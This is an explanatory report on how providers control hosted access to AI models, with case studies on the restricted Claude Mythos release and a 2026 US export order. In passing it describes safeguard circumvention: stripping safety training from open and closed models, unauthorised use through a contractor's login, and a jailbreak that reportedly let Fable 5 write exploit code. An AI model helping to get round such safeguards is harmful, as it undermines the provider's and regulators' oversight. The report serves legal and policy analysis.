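# Provider-controlled access to AI models: can lawyers and regulators rely on it?

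## What provider-controlled access is and what the law can ask of it

Under provider-controlled access, the company that develops an AI model (the provider) keeps the model on servers it controls, and others can use it only by sending requests over a network. Users never receive the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, so by withholding them the provider decides who may use the model, for what purposes, and which records to keep. Most frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time) reach the public this way, including OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models.

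A provider's decisions about access now matter to people outside the company. A regulator may treat a provider's restrictions as evidence that the provider has met a safety duty. A government may order the provider to deny someone access. A court or the police may want to know what a particular person typed. Whether the provider's controls can serve these purposes depends on where the provider can intervene between the user's typing and the model's answer.

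### How a request travels

A person types a prompt into either a chat window that the provider runs or an application that another company has built on the model. Such an application sends the prompt through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model on the provider's servers. The company that built the application is the provider's business customer, and the provider may never deal with the person who typed the prompt.

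The provider's servers accept requests only from recognised accounts, so the provider can refuse a user before any text reaches the model, and can close the account later. It can also give different people access to different models. Anthropic's support page *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as generally available and Claude Mythos 5.2 as available only to approved partners.

After a user sends a request, safety classifiers check it. These are separate programs that flag or block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to detect breaches of the company's usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with the model. Several run at once, each for a different type of breach. If one flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions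 that steer Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply altogether. Even without the classifiers, the model may refuse some requests because its developers have trained it to do so.

The answer goes back by the same route, and the provider usually keeps a record. According to OpenAI's documentation for API customers, its abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts, responses and the classifiers' outputs, by default for up to 30 days. Providers can use such records for slower checks. Anthropic's software summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries account by account, since an automated influence campaign can look harmless one message at a time. Its staff investigate patterns of violations, and the company warns users or, in severe cases, closes their accounts. Anthropic says its classifiers must process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so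 people can have read only a very small fraction of the text. The presence of a conversation in a provider's logs therefore does not show that anyone at the provider knew about it.

### Structured access

The standard account of why a developer would control access in this way is *Structured Access* (2022), by Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford. The paper describes a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer constructs by technical and often bureaucratic means. The developer wants to prevent harmful use, intended or not, and to prevent users from escaping the restrictions by changing the system or building their own copy. Each aim has its own set of controls.

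Use controls govern who may use the system, for what purpose and with which capabilities. Some are built into the software, and others are part of the procedure for getting access. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses. The developer could use a software control, such as removing medical text from the training data, or a procedural control, such as vetting users and turning away anyone who wants the model for diagnosis. The procedural control is much more precise, because it can distinguish between two customers who would send exactly the same words. Its weakness is that it relies on what those customers tell the provider about themselves. Legal rules often depend on who a person is and what that person is doing, so a lawyer asking about access controls will mostly be asking about procedural ones and will have to deal with this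 weakness.

Controls on modification and reproduction protect the controls on use. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer trained it not to do, and someone who holds the training code and data can run the training again with different settings. A user who has only an interface can do neither, but they can still collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them. Shevlane calls this model stealing, and a provider can hinder it by capping the number of queries. A provider can also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) while keeping the weights on its servers, and can vet the changes they propose.

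Provider-controlled access is possible because a model is both a file, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without having the file. Shevlane compares using a model without the file to having a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Releasing only some of the information about a dual-use technology is a poor way to control it, because users will know either too little to use it or enough to use it however they like. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. Worried about offensive outputs, they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate anything with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

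Hosting avoids the dilemma because each use has to pass through the provider's machines. The provider can watch for breaches, change the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list what a host can do after release: monitor, limit rates, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. They point out that a developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy, as happens with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of one such model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn that public downloads leave decision-makers knowing less about who uses a model and how.

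None of this makes a hosted model safe. Toh and Jain also cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its own fine-tuning interface. The advantage of hosting is that the provider can detect such an attack and cut the attacker off, but only if it monitors for attacks.

Shevlane considered building the same restrictions into software that runs on the user's own computer, using licence keys, encrypted weights or models designed to stop working if someone alters them. He judged that this would be difficult and used the hosted service as his main example.

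### From GPT-2 to the release gradient

Developers had been moving toward provider-controlled access for some years. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, because it expected the smaller versions to write less convincing fake news. Shevlane classes this as selective disclosure rather than structured access, though people often cite it as the beginning of controlled release. The smaller models were worse at nearly everything, including harmless tasks, so limiting size was a crude way to hold back one ability. OpenAI also had no control over what people did to a model once they had downloaded it.

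With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead kept control of the model and let approved users reach it through an API, partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern about mass-produced disinformation. It sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (pulling keywords from a passage), those it prohibited (spam) and those it would judge case by case (writing social media posts). It did not allow developers to build open-ended chatbots, though its documentation suggested that a bot confined to mathematics questions would probably be approved. By the end of 2022, OpenAI was itself offering the public an open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. Providers can change the rules they write, which matters to anyone proposing to rely on them.

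Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, put these choices on a scale with six levels:

1. fully closed, where nobody outside the developer has access;
2. gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2;
3. hosted access, where people use the model through a simple interface such as a chat page;
4. cloud-based or API access, where outsiders can build on the model and study it somewhat more closely;
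5. downloadable, where they can have the model itself;
6. fully open, where they can have the training data and the other components too.

More open access makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and research, but makes its risks harder for the developer to control. Models released at intermediate levels of access can leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

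The scale measures what a developer has made available, not what people can practically use. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model with published weights, took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. A closed model with a good chat page may have far more users. One model can also sit at several points on the scale at once because, as Kembery and colleagues stress, access is always a particular group's access to a particular part of a model in a particular way. For example, the public may have a chat page while a government institute has a version with the safeguards off. Asking whether a model is open or closed is therefore usually too coarse for legal purposes. It helps more to ask who could stop a given use and who would know about it.

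### The charge that this concentrates power

A provider that can stop a use has power over the user. Solaiman lists concentration of power first among the considerations in any release decision, and Shevlane calls it the obvious criticism of his own proposal. Developers may make bad decisions about who gets which capabilities, particularly when they also sell the service, and nobody may be able to hold them accountable.

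Shevlane mainly argues that the law can bind the developers who control access. Just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors, they could forbid developers to grant access that undermines rules on the use of AI. They could go further and set standards for which capabilities developers may offer, in what form and to whom, or require developers to give outside researchers access.

He also doubts that giving everyone the model would spread power. Borrowing from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, he distinguishes the freedom to use something from power over how others use it. Open release gives people only the freedom. A tool may also mostly serve people who are already powerful. Selling handcuffs everywhere, for example, would not change who has the authority to arrest people.

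A legislature that wants to limit some use of AI is better off with a handful of companies to instruct than with a million downloaded copies. But the comparison with alcohol makes the provider's job look easier than it is. A shop assistant checks a customer's age against a state-issued card, while a provider often has to judge a user's purpose from text that honest and dishonest users might word identically. An inspector can send a test prompt to a model as easily as a teenager into a shop, but one refusal is poor evidence about millions of other requests. For a deeper inspection, the inspector needs the company's help. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a supervisor will need the laboratory to provide access and help interpret the findings, and that many of the people qualified for such work have been employed by a laboratory or will be one day.

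There are other objections to provider control. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) grants that the provider knows the model best but objects that it does not bear the full context of each downstream use, which the paper calls "authority without consequence". Toh and Jain would have regulatory bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, run the tiers of access instead of developers. That would address the commercial conflict of interest, but it would move the power to the state without dispersing it, and users in other countries may not feel much better off.

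Shevlane deliberately left out legal instruments. He mentions licences that specify how people may use a model only to say that developers could combine them with his methods. Solaiman does discuss licences, and finds them hard to enforce once a model is downloadable because nobody can fully monitor what users do with it. The theory therefore describes access controls well and includes the possibility that law could bind whoever runs them, but it does not settle what legal weight the controls should have.

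### Proof, execution and information

Lawyers and officials can rely on a provider's access controls in three ways, and a control that works well for one may be useless for another.

A provider may cite its access controls as evidence that it has met a duty. The European Union's AI Act places safety obligations on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code's examples of safety mitigations include phased access, in which a provider starts with API access for registered users and widens it after successful monitoring. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may also show compliance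 by other means. When a provider relies on an access control as evidence, the other side can challenge whether it worked as the provider described and, if access was limited to registered users, whether anyone checked their names.

Providers can also use their access controls to carry out an official order. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to certain models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators saw this as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model, where earlier controls had dealt with shipments of chips or transfers of weights. Such an order makes sense only for a hosted model, since nobody can recall a file that is already on other people's computers. To comply, the provider must be able to tell who falls under the order, and it may not be able to if it has never had to ask its customers about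 their nationality, for example.

The last use of provider-controlled access is to give public authorities information. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls this regulatory visibility and lists several routes to it: voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The paper is mainly about how companies develop models, and the law has moved faster on that than on what customers do with models afterwards. Under the AI Act's provision on evaluations, *Article 92* (European Commission), the Commission may request access to a model through APIs or other technical means, including source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, July 2026), this can extend to the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission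 may also require the provider to switch off logging of its evaluators' activity. The list does not include customers' prompts or account records. An evaluator with access to the hosting infrastructure might come across them, but the power exists for examining the model.

### One request, four views

An invented case shows how far these views differ. A technician at a security firm uses a coding application that a software company built on a provider's model. She describes the remote-access page of a town's waterworks and asks for code to get past the login, adding that the town has hired her firm to test it. A classifier flags the prompt as possible cyber misuse, the system steers the reply, and she gets general advice but no code. Two weeks later, somebody breaks into the waterworks.

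The provider has the prompt, the answer, the flag and the software company's account, but it may well not have the technician's name. Anthropic lets business customers decide whether to pass on an identifier for each end user and advises them to hash it, which turns it into a code that does not reveal the person. At best, the provider can tell that one unnamed person sent forty such prompts, but not whether the town hired anyone. Some business customers also arrange for the provider to keep no content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which OpenAI would learn only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer would receive the full alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar scheme, in which the flags go to the customer and no Anthropic employee needs to review them.

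The software company, as the business customer, knows who the technician is, or at least who pays for her account. It can keep its own log of prompts and replies, but it cannot see inside the model. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) reports an audit of a business in this position. The audit found that the business had no access to the model's weights or to traces of its internal workings, and that the vendor could update the model. The software company could therefore show an investigator the steered reply, but could not explain it or promise that the same prompt would produce the same reply today.

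Once someone brings the matter before a court, the court can obtain whatever records the two companies still hold and the law lets it demand. Together, the provider's log and the software company's log would link a name to a prompt and a flag, which neither company could do alone. If both companies have deleted their logs, the court has only the technician's laptop and her testimony. Even with full records, it would learn about one user and almost nothing about how the provider handled everyone else who asked for the same thing.

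By contrast, if the European Commission obtained access to the model, it could send the technician's prompt itself, with and without the classifiers running, to test how well the provider's defences handle requests of that type. The test would not show that she had ever sent the prompt, so someone would have to tell the authorities. The law already requires providers to do this in one area. OpenAI must report apparent child sexual abuse material, and it keeps images flagged as such for manual review even where it has promised a customer to retain nothing else. An authority would learn of a prompt about a waterworks only if some other law required a report or someone at one of the two companies chose to make one.

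## Claude Mythos Preview: a company chooses who may use a dangerous model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. It was a general-purpose model but unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. In the launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

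An attacker and a defender would both ask such a model to look for flaws, so a classifier that reads only the request has little information to tell them apart. In its June 2026 post *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. In the meantime, it gave the model only to organisations it had chosen, so that they could repair important software before other companies built equally capable models. In Shevlane's terms, this was almost purely a procedural control, and it depended on which organisations got access and how well they protected it.

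### Choosing the partners

The launch partners were three large cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), one bank (JPMorganChase) and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and it promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The Financial Times's *UK in talks with Anthropic over Mythos access for banks* described the early group as almost exclusively American. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through an existing programme. Banks seem to have joined by invitation. In June, PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) reported one such invitation to an American lender.

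On 30 April, Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that US officials had objected to Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos. The officials reportedly feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement printed in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Nobody has reported a legal power behind the objection. Still, Anthropic announced no large expansion until 2 June, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government.

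Anthropic then admitted about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new members. The criterion is sensible, but without the names outsiders could not check how Anthropic had applied it.

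On 6 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access. It moved Glasswing's members into one tier, and security teams outside Glasswing can now apply for access.

### What the partners agreed to

Anthropic's system card, the technical report it published with the model, states that partners received the model for defensive cybersecurity only and that the ordinary usage policy still applied. Much less is public about the contracts. Anthropic told Reuters that there was never a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but that it had written confidentiality into partners' agreements at their request. Partners worried that attackers would single them out, and they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings. According to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026),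 the company loosened these terms in mid-May. Partners could then generally disclose that they belonged to the project and, at their own discretion, share findings with other companies, regulators, government agencies, the media or the public, subject to the usual responsible disclosure norms.

For the first five weeks, then, a supervisor who asked what the model had found in a bank's systems might have been refused an answer because of a confidentiality clause. Supervisors usually have statutory powers to question the banks they oversee, and a private contract does not override those powers. But they have to know which banks to ask. A supervisor had nobody to question if none of its banks were in the project, or if it could not find out which ones were.

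### Uninvited users

On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. They had reportedly not used it for cybersecurity. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment. Fortune (2026) added that the group got in partly because one member worked for a third-party contractor.

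Anthropic had vetted organisations, but any of an organisation's employees, suppliers or suppliers' employees may hold a working login. A request made with a borrowed login looks much like any other on the provider's servers. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's monitoring had detected anything in the two weeks before journalists did, since the company said only that it was investigating a report. When Anthropic expanded the project in June, each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access.

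Hosting limited the damage. The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. For the same reason, the episode probably fell outside the main American reporting duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents". The law firm Freshfields summarises these as including unauthorised access to model weights that results in injury, loss of control that causes injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model. Unauthorised use of a restricted model that harms no one does not obviously fit any of these categories. The public learned of the failure from an anonymous source who talked to a reporter.

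### Which public bodies had access

Some public bodies tested the model, some used it to defend their own networks, and others had only a briefing.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the preview and published its results. In late April the Financial Times called Britain the only government outside the United States known to have had access. But that access depended on Anthropic's goodwill. On 1 September Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, without letting the institute test it first, although comparable American bodies did get it, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute had previously received models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.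 Anthropic has not explained the change. It may be a single decision, and OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra to test at about the same time. But the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex had a point when he wrote that the institute "has no teeth" if it relies on companies to volunteer their models.

In Washington, agencies' access to the model did not match their responsibilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the National Security Agency was using it, even though its parent, the Department of Defense, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's American counterpart, was reportedly testing the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, had received a briefing but not access. The Treasury was still negotiating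 for access.

CISA was still waiting for access to the model in June, when a White House official called that access "imminent", according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). The article also reported that officials were discussing whether CISA should use the model to scan other agencies' networks. That month, Defense One (2026) reported that senior technology officials in several agencies were frustrated because the White House had given them no guidance on adopting it. By then, the government's indecision seems to have held agencies back at least as much as Anthropic did.

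As far as is publicly known, central banks and financial supervisors received information about the model but not access to it. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules for the G20 countries, at the request of its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey. *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, based on documents released under access-to-information rules, that the regulator emailed bank technology chiefs in April to warn them about the model.

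Commercial banks outside the first group also had to ask for access. On 16 April an Anthropic executive said British financial institutions would have the model within the next week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). About a week later they were still asking, and Anthropic would not commit to a timeline.

The European Union waited longest. According to IAPP, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. In late May, European Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Glasswing, but the two sides still had to agree on terms. Agence Europe's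 *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes talks about secure arrangements on the European side. One European worry was how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

In mid-June a US export order cut off foreign users from Anthropic's newest models for some weeks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing one of them, Mythos 5, until September, after discussions between Anthropic and the European Commission, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

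Anthropic mostly answered these requests by offering a briefing, a later date or a negotiation, and it seems not to have publicly refused any of them outright. It did reportedly turn down a member of a Chinese think tank who asked for access at a conference in Singapore in April, though China's embassy in Washington said it knew nothing of the request.

### Praise and complaint

Many officials approved of the restriction. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, and Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, both praised Anthropic for limiting access. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who was not part of the project, also supported it in a launch-day post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

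The complaints were about who had access. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have the model, to keep competition fair and to prevent misuse. According to The Next Web, the European Central Bank, euro-area finance ministers and several member states also demanded access. Officials can be glad that the public does not have a hacking tool and still want their own banks to have it before a rival's.

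An excluded bank lost less than the complaints imply when it came to software that it shared with everyone else. If Microsoft used the model to find a flaw in one of its products, every customer got the repair. One executive at a large British company told the Financial Times that they had discussed specific vulnerabilities with American companies that had access, and that groups were talking to Microsoft about patches. But nobody else was going to scan the bank's own code. JPMorganChase could use the model to scan its code in April, while a British or German competitor had to use a weaker model and was at risk if attackers had a better one.

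The head start was also temporary. In June Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The restriction's usefulness therefore depended largely on how many flaws people fixed in the meantime, and the fixes came slowly. In its May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. The usual 90-day disclosure window was still open, so more patches were on the way, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

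### What the law required

No law seems to have required Anthropic to withhold the model. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, finds that California's act does not explicitly ban releasing a model that carries catastrophic risks. A large developer must assess those risks and review its mitigations when it decides to deploy, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. CMS concludes that release is broadly up to the company.

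Anthropic's own rules did not require the restriction either. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a footnote in the system card states that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from" that policy. Under the policy, Anthropic had judged catastrophic risks from the model to be low. So a lawyer could not cite the restriction as proof that Anthropic had obeyed a rule, or sue to enforce such a rule if the company changed its mind.

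EU law was less clear. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as Anthropic has, commit to fully assessing systemic risk before they place a model on the EU market, and to going ahead only if the risk is acceptable. CMS had little doubt that these rules cover models like Mythos, but it was unsure whether they applied to one that Anthropic had not released in the EU. It thought Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing before a market release. That argument looks weaker after June, when members reportedly included organisations in France, Germany and Italy, because under the AI Act a company can place a model on the market without charging for it. Even if the rules did apply, they cover the model's safety and don't determine which bank should get it first.

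An excluded bank had no obvious legal claim, because a private company can generally choose its customers and judicial review is a remedy against public bodies. The most likely route was competition law. The EU treaties forbid a dominant company from abusing its position, which can include refusing to supply something indispensable or putting some customers at a disadvantage by treating them differently from similar ones. A bank could have pointed to JPMorganChase as a similar customer that had access. But it would first have had to prove that Anthropic was dominant in a market that was a few weeks old, and Anthropic would have replied that it had good security reasons for expanding access slowly. American courts are even more reluctant to force a company to deal with someone. In either jurisdiction, the preview would have ended before the case was decided.

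Governments could seek access to Mythos through diplomacy, by offering Anthropic their cooperation or appealing to Washington. The European Commission could also point to its enforcement powers under the AI Act, which were to start in August 2026. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it would then "ensure to receive, if needed" access to the model.

### Checking the claims from outside

Anthropic said it restricted the model because the model was dangerous, and Anthropic was also the main source of information on how dangerous it was. CMS notes that sceptics would see a publicity stunt, but considers it naive to dismiss the warnings. By June, Foo was reporting for Reuters that some experts' early fears "now seem overstated".

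The best independent evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, points out that the institute had run the same kinds of tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on equal terms. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports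 that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts a month later.

These targets were easy because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The tests support the claim that Mythos Preview was a real advance over earlier models, but they do not show how much harm a public release would have done.

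Anthropic's own counts are harder to judge, but outside reviewers checked some of them. The model had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high- or critical-severity. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were that severe. So the model was usually right that there was a flaw but often overrated its severity. Mozilla's experience is also some evidence. While testing the model, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

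Anthropic had given all these testers access. Researchers without access could study published patches and advisories, and they could give other models the same problems. In one such test, all eight of the openly available models tried could identify a flaw that Anthropic had highlighted at the launch. That undercuts the idea that only Mythos could identify such flaws, although it is easier to recognise a flaw that somebody has already found than to discover one in a large body of code. For flaws that nobody had patched yet, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are strings computed from the details. Outsiders have to take these findings on trust until Anthropic releases the details, when anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm that the company had the details in April.

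Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues described a related problem in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They argued that providers' terms of service deter honest safety testing, because a researcher who probes a model for dangerous behaviour looks like a user who wants it, and the provider may close the account or sue. They asked companies to promise not to take legal action over good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) and to protect the researchers from suspension (a technical safe harbour). They also suggested that providers let independent bodies, such as universities, help decide which researchers to trust.

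The proposal has had mixed success. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a related exemption from the ban on circumventing digital locks, saying that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts, not from copyright law. Signatories to the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate legally or technically against external evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. But the promise protects only evaluators whom the provider has already admitted, using criteria that the provider publishes.

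Even a full safe harbour would not have helped researchers outside Glasswing, because they had no account for Anthropic to suspend. They would have needed someone other than Anthropic to decide whom to admit. Anthropic suggested in its launch post that an independent third-party body might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind in the medium term, but the three tiers it opened in October are part of its own programme.

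## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: an order to exclude foreign nationals

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, a dangerous model. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government used export law to take over that decision for the model's successors.

Anthropic released the successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work.

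### The letter and the shutdown

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the company needed a licence to send Fable 5 or Mythos 5 out of the United States, to move either model between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a "foreign person" inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement would last until the Commerce Department sent another letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

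Within hours of the order, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic could comply the same evening because it hosts the models, but it had to do much more than the order required.

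The shutdown also cut off users the government presumably wanted to have access. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while still evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

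Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A jailbreak prompted the letter. Jailbreaks are ways of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards, and researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one for Fable 5. The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and what happened next.

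The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein presents it alongside Anthropic's account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). According to Sacks, a partner both sides trusted demonstrated the jailbreak, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He also said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

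Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, that it had seen the technique find only a few minor, known software flaws. In a post on 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

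This comparison is the best public evidence on either side. If weaker models do the same thing without a jailbreak, an attacker gains little from the jailbreak. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, on the examples in a single report, and the tests do not show what else the jailbreak might have made possible.

Both sides also rely on the same government testers. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office in charge of export controls. At a House hearing in July, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). As far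 as is publicly known, Commerce has not released that evaluation.

Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over the company's usage policy. In February 2026 the government had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, citing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued in California and brought a separate, narrower case in Washington. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin held in the California case that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), and Anthropic has since asked that court to reconsider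 (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order, but that does not show that the earlier dispute caused it.

### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. His letter of 26 June let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because Anthropic already limited it to organisations that the government could approve one by one.

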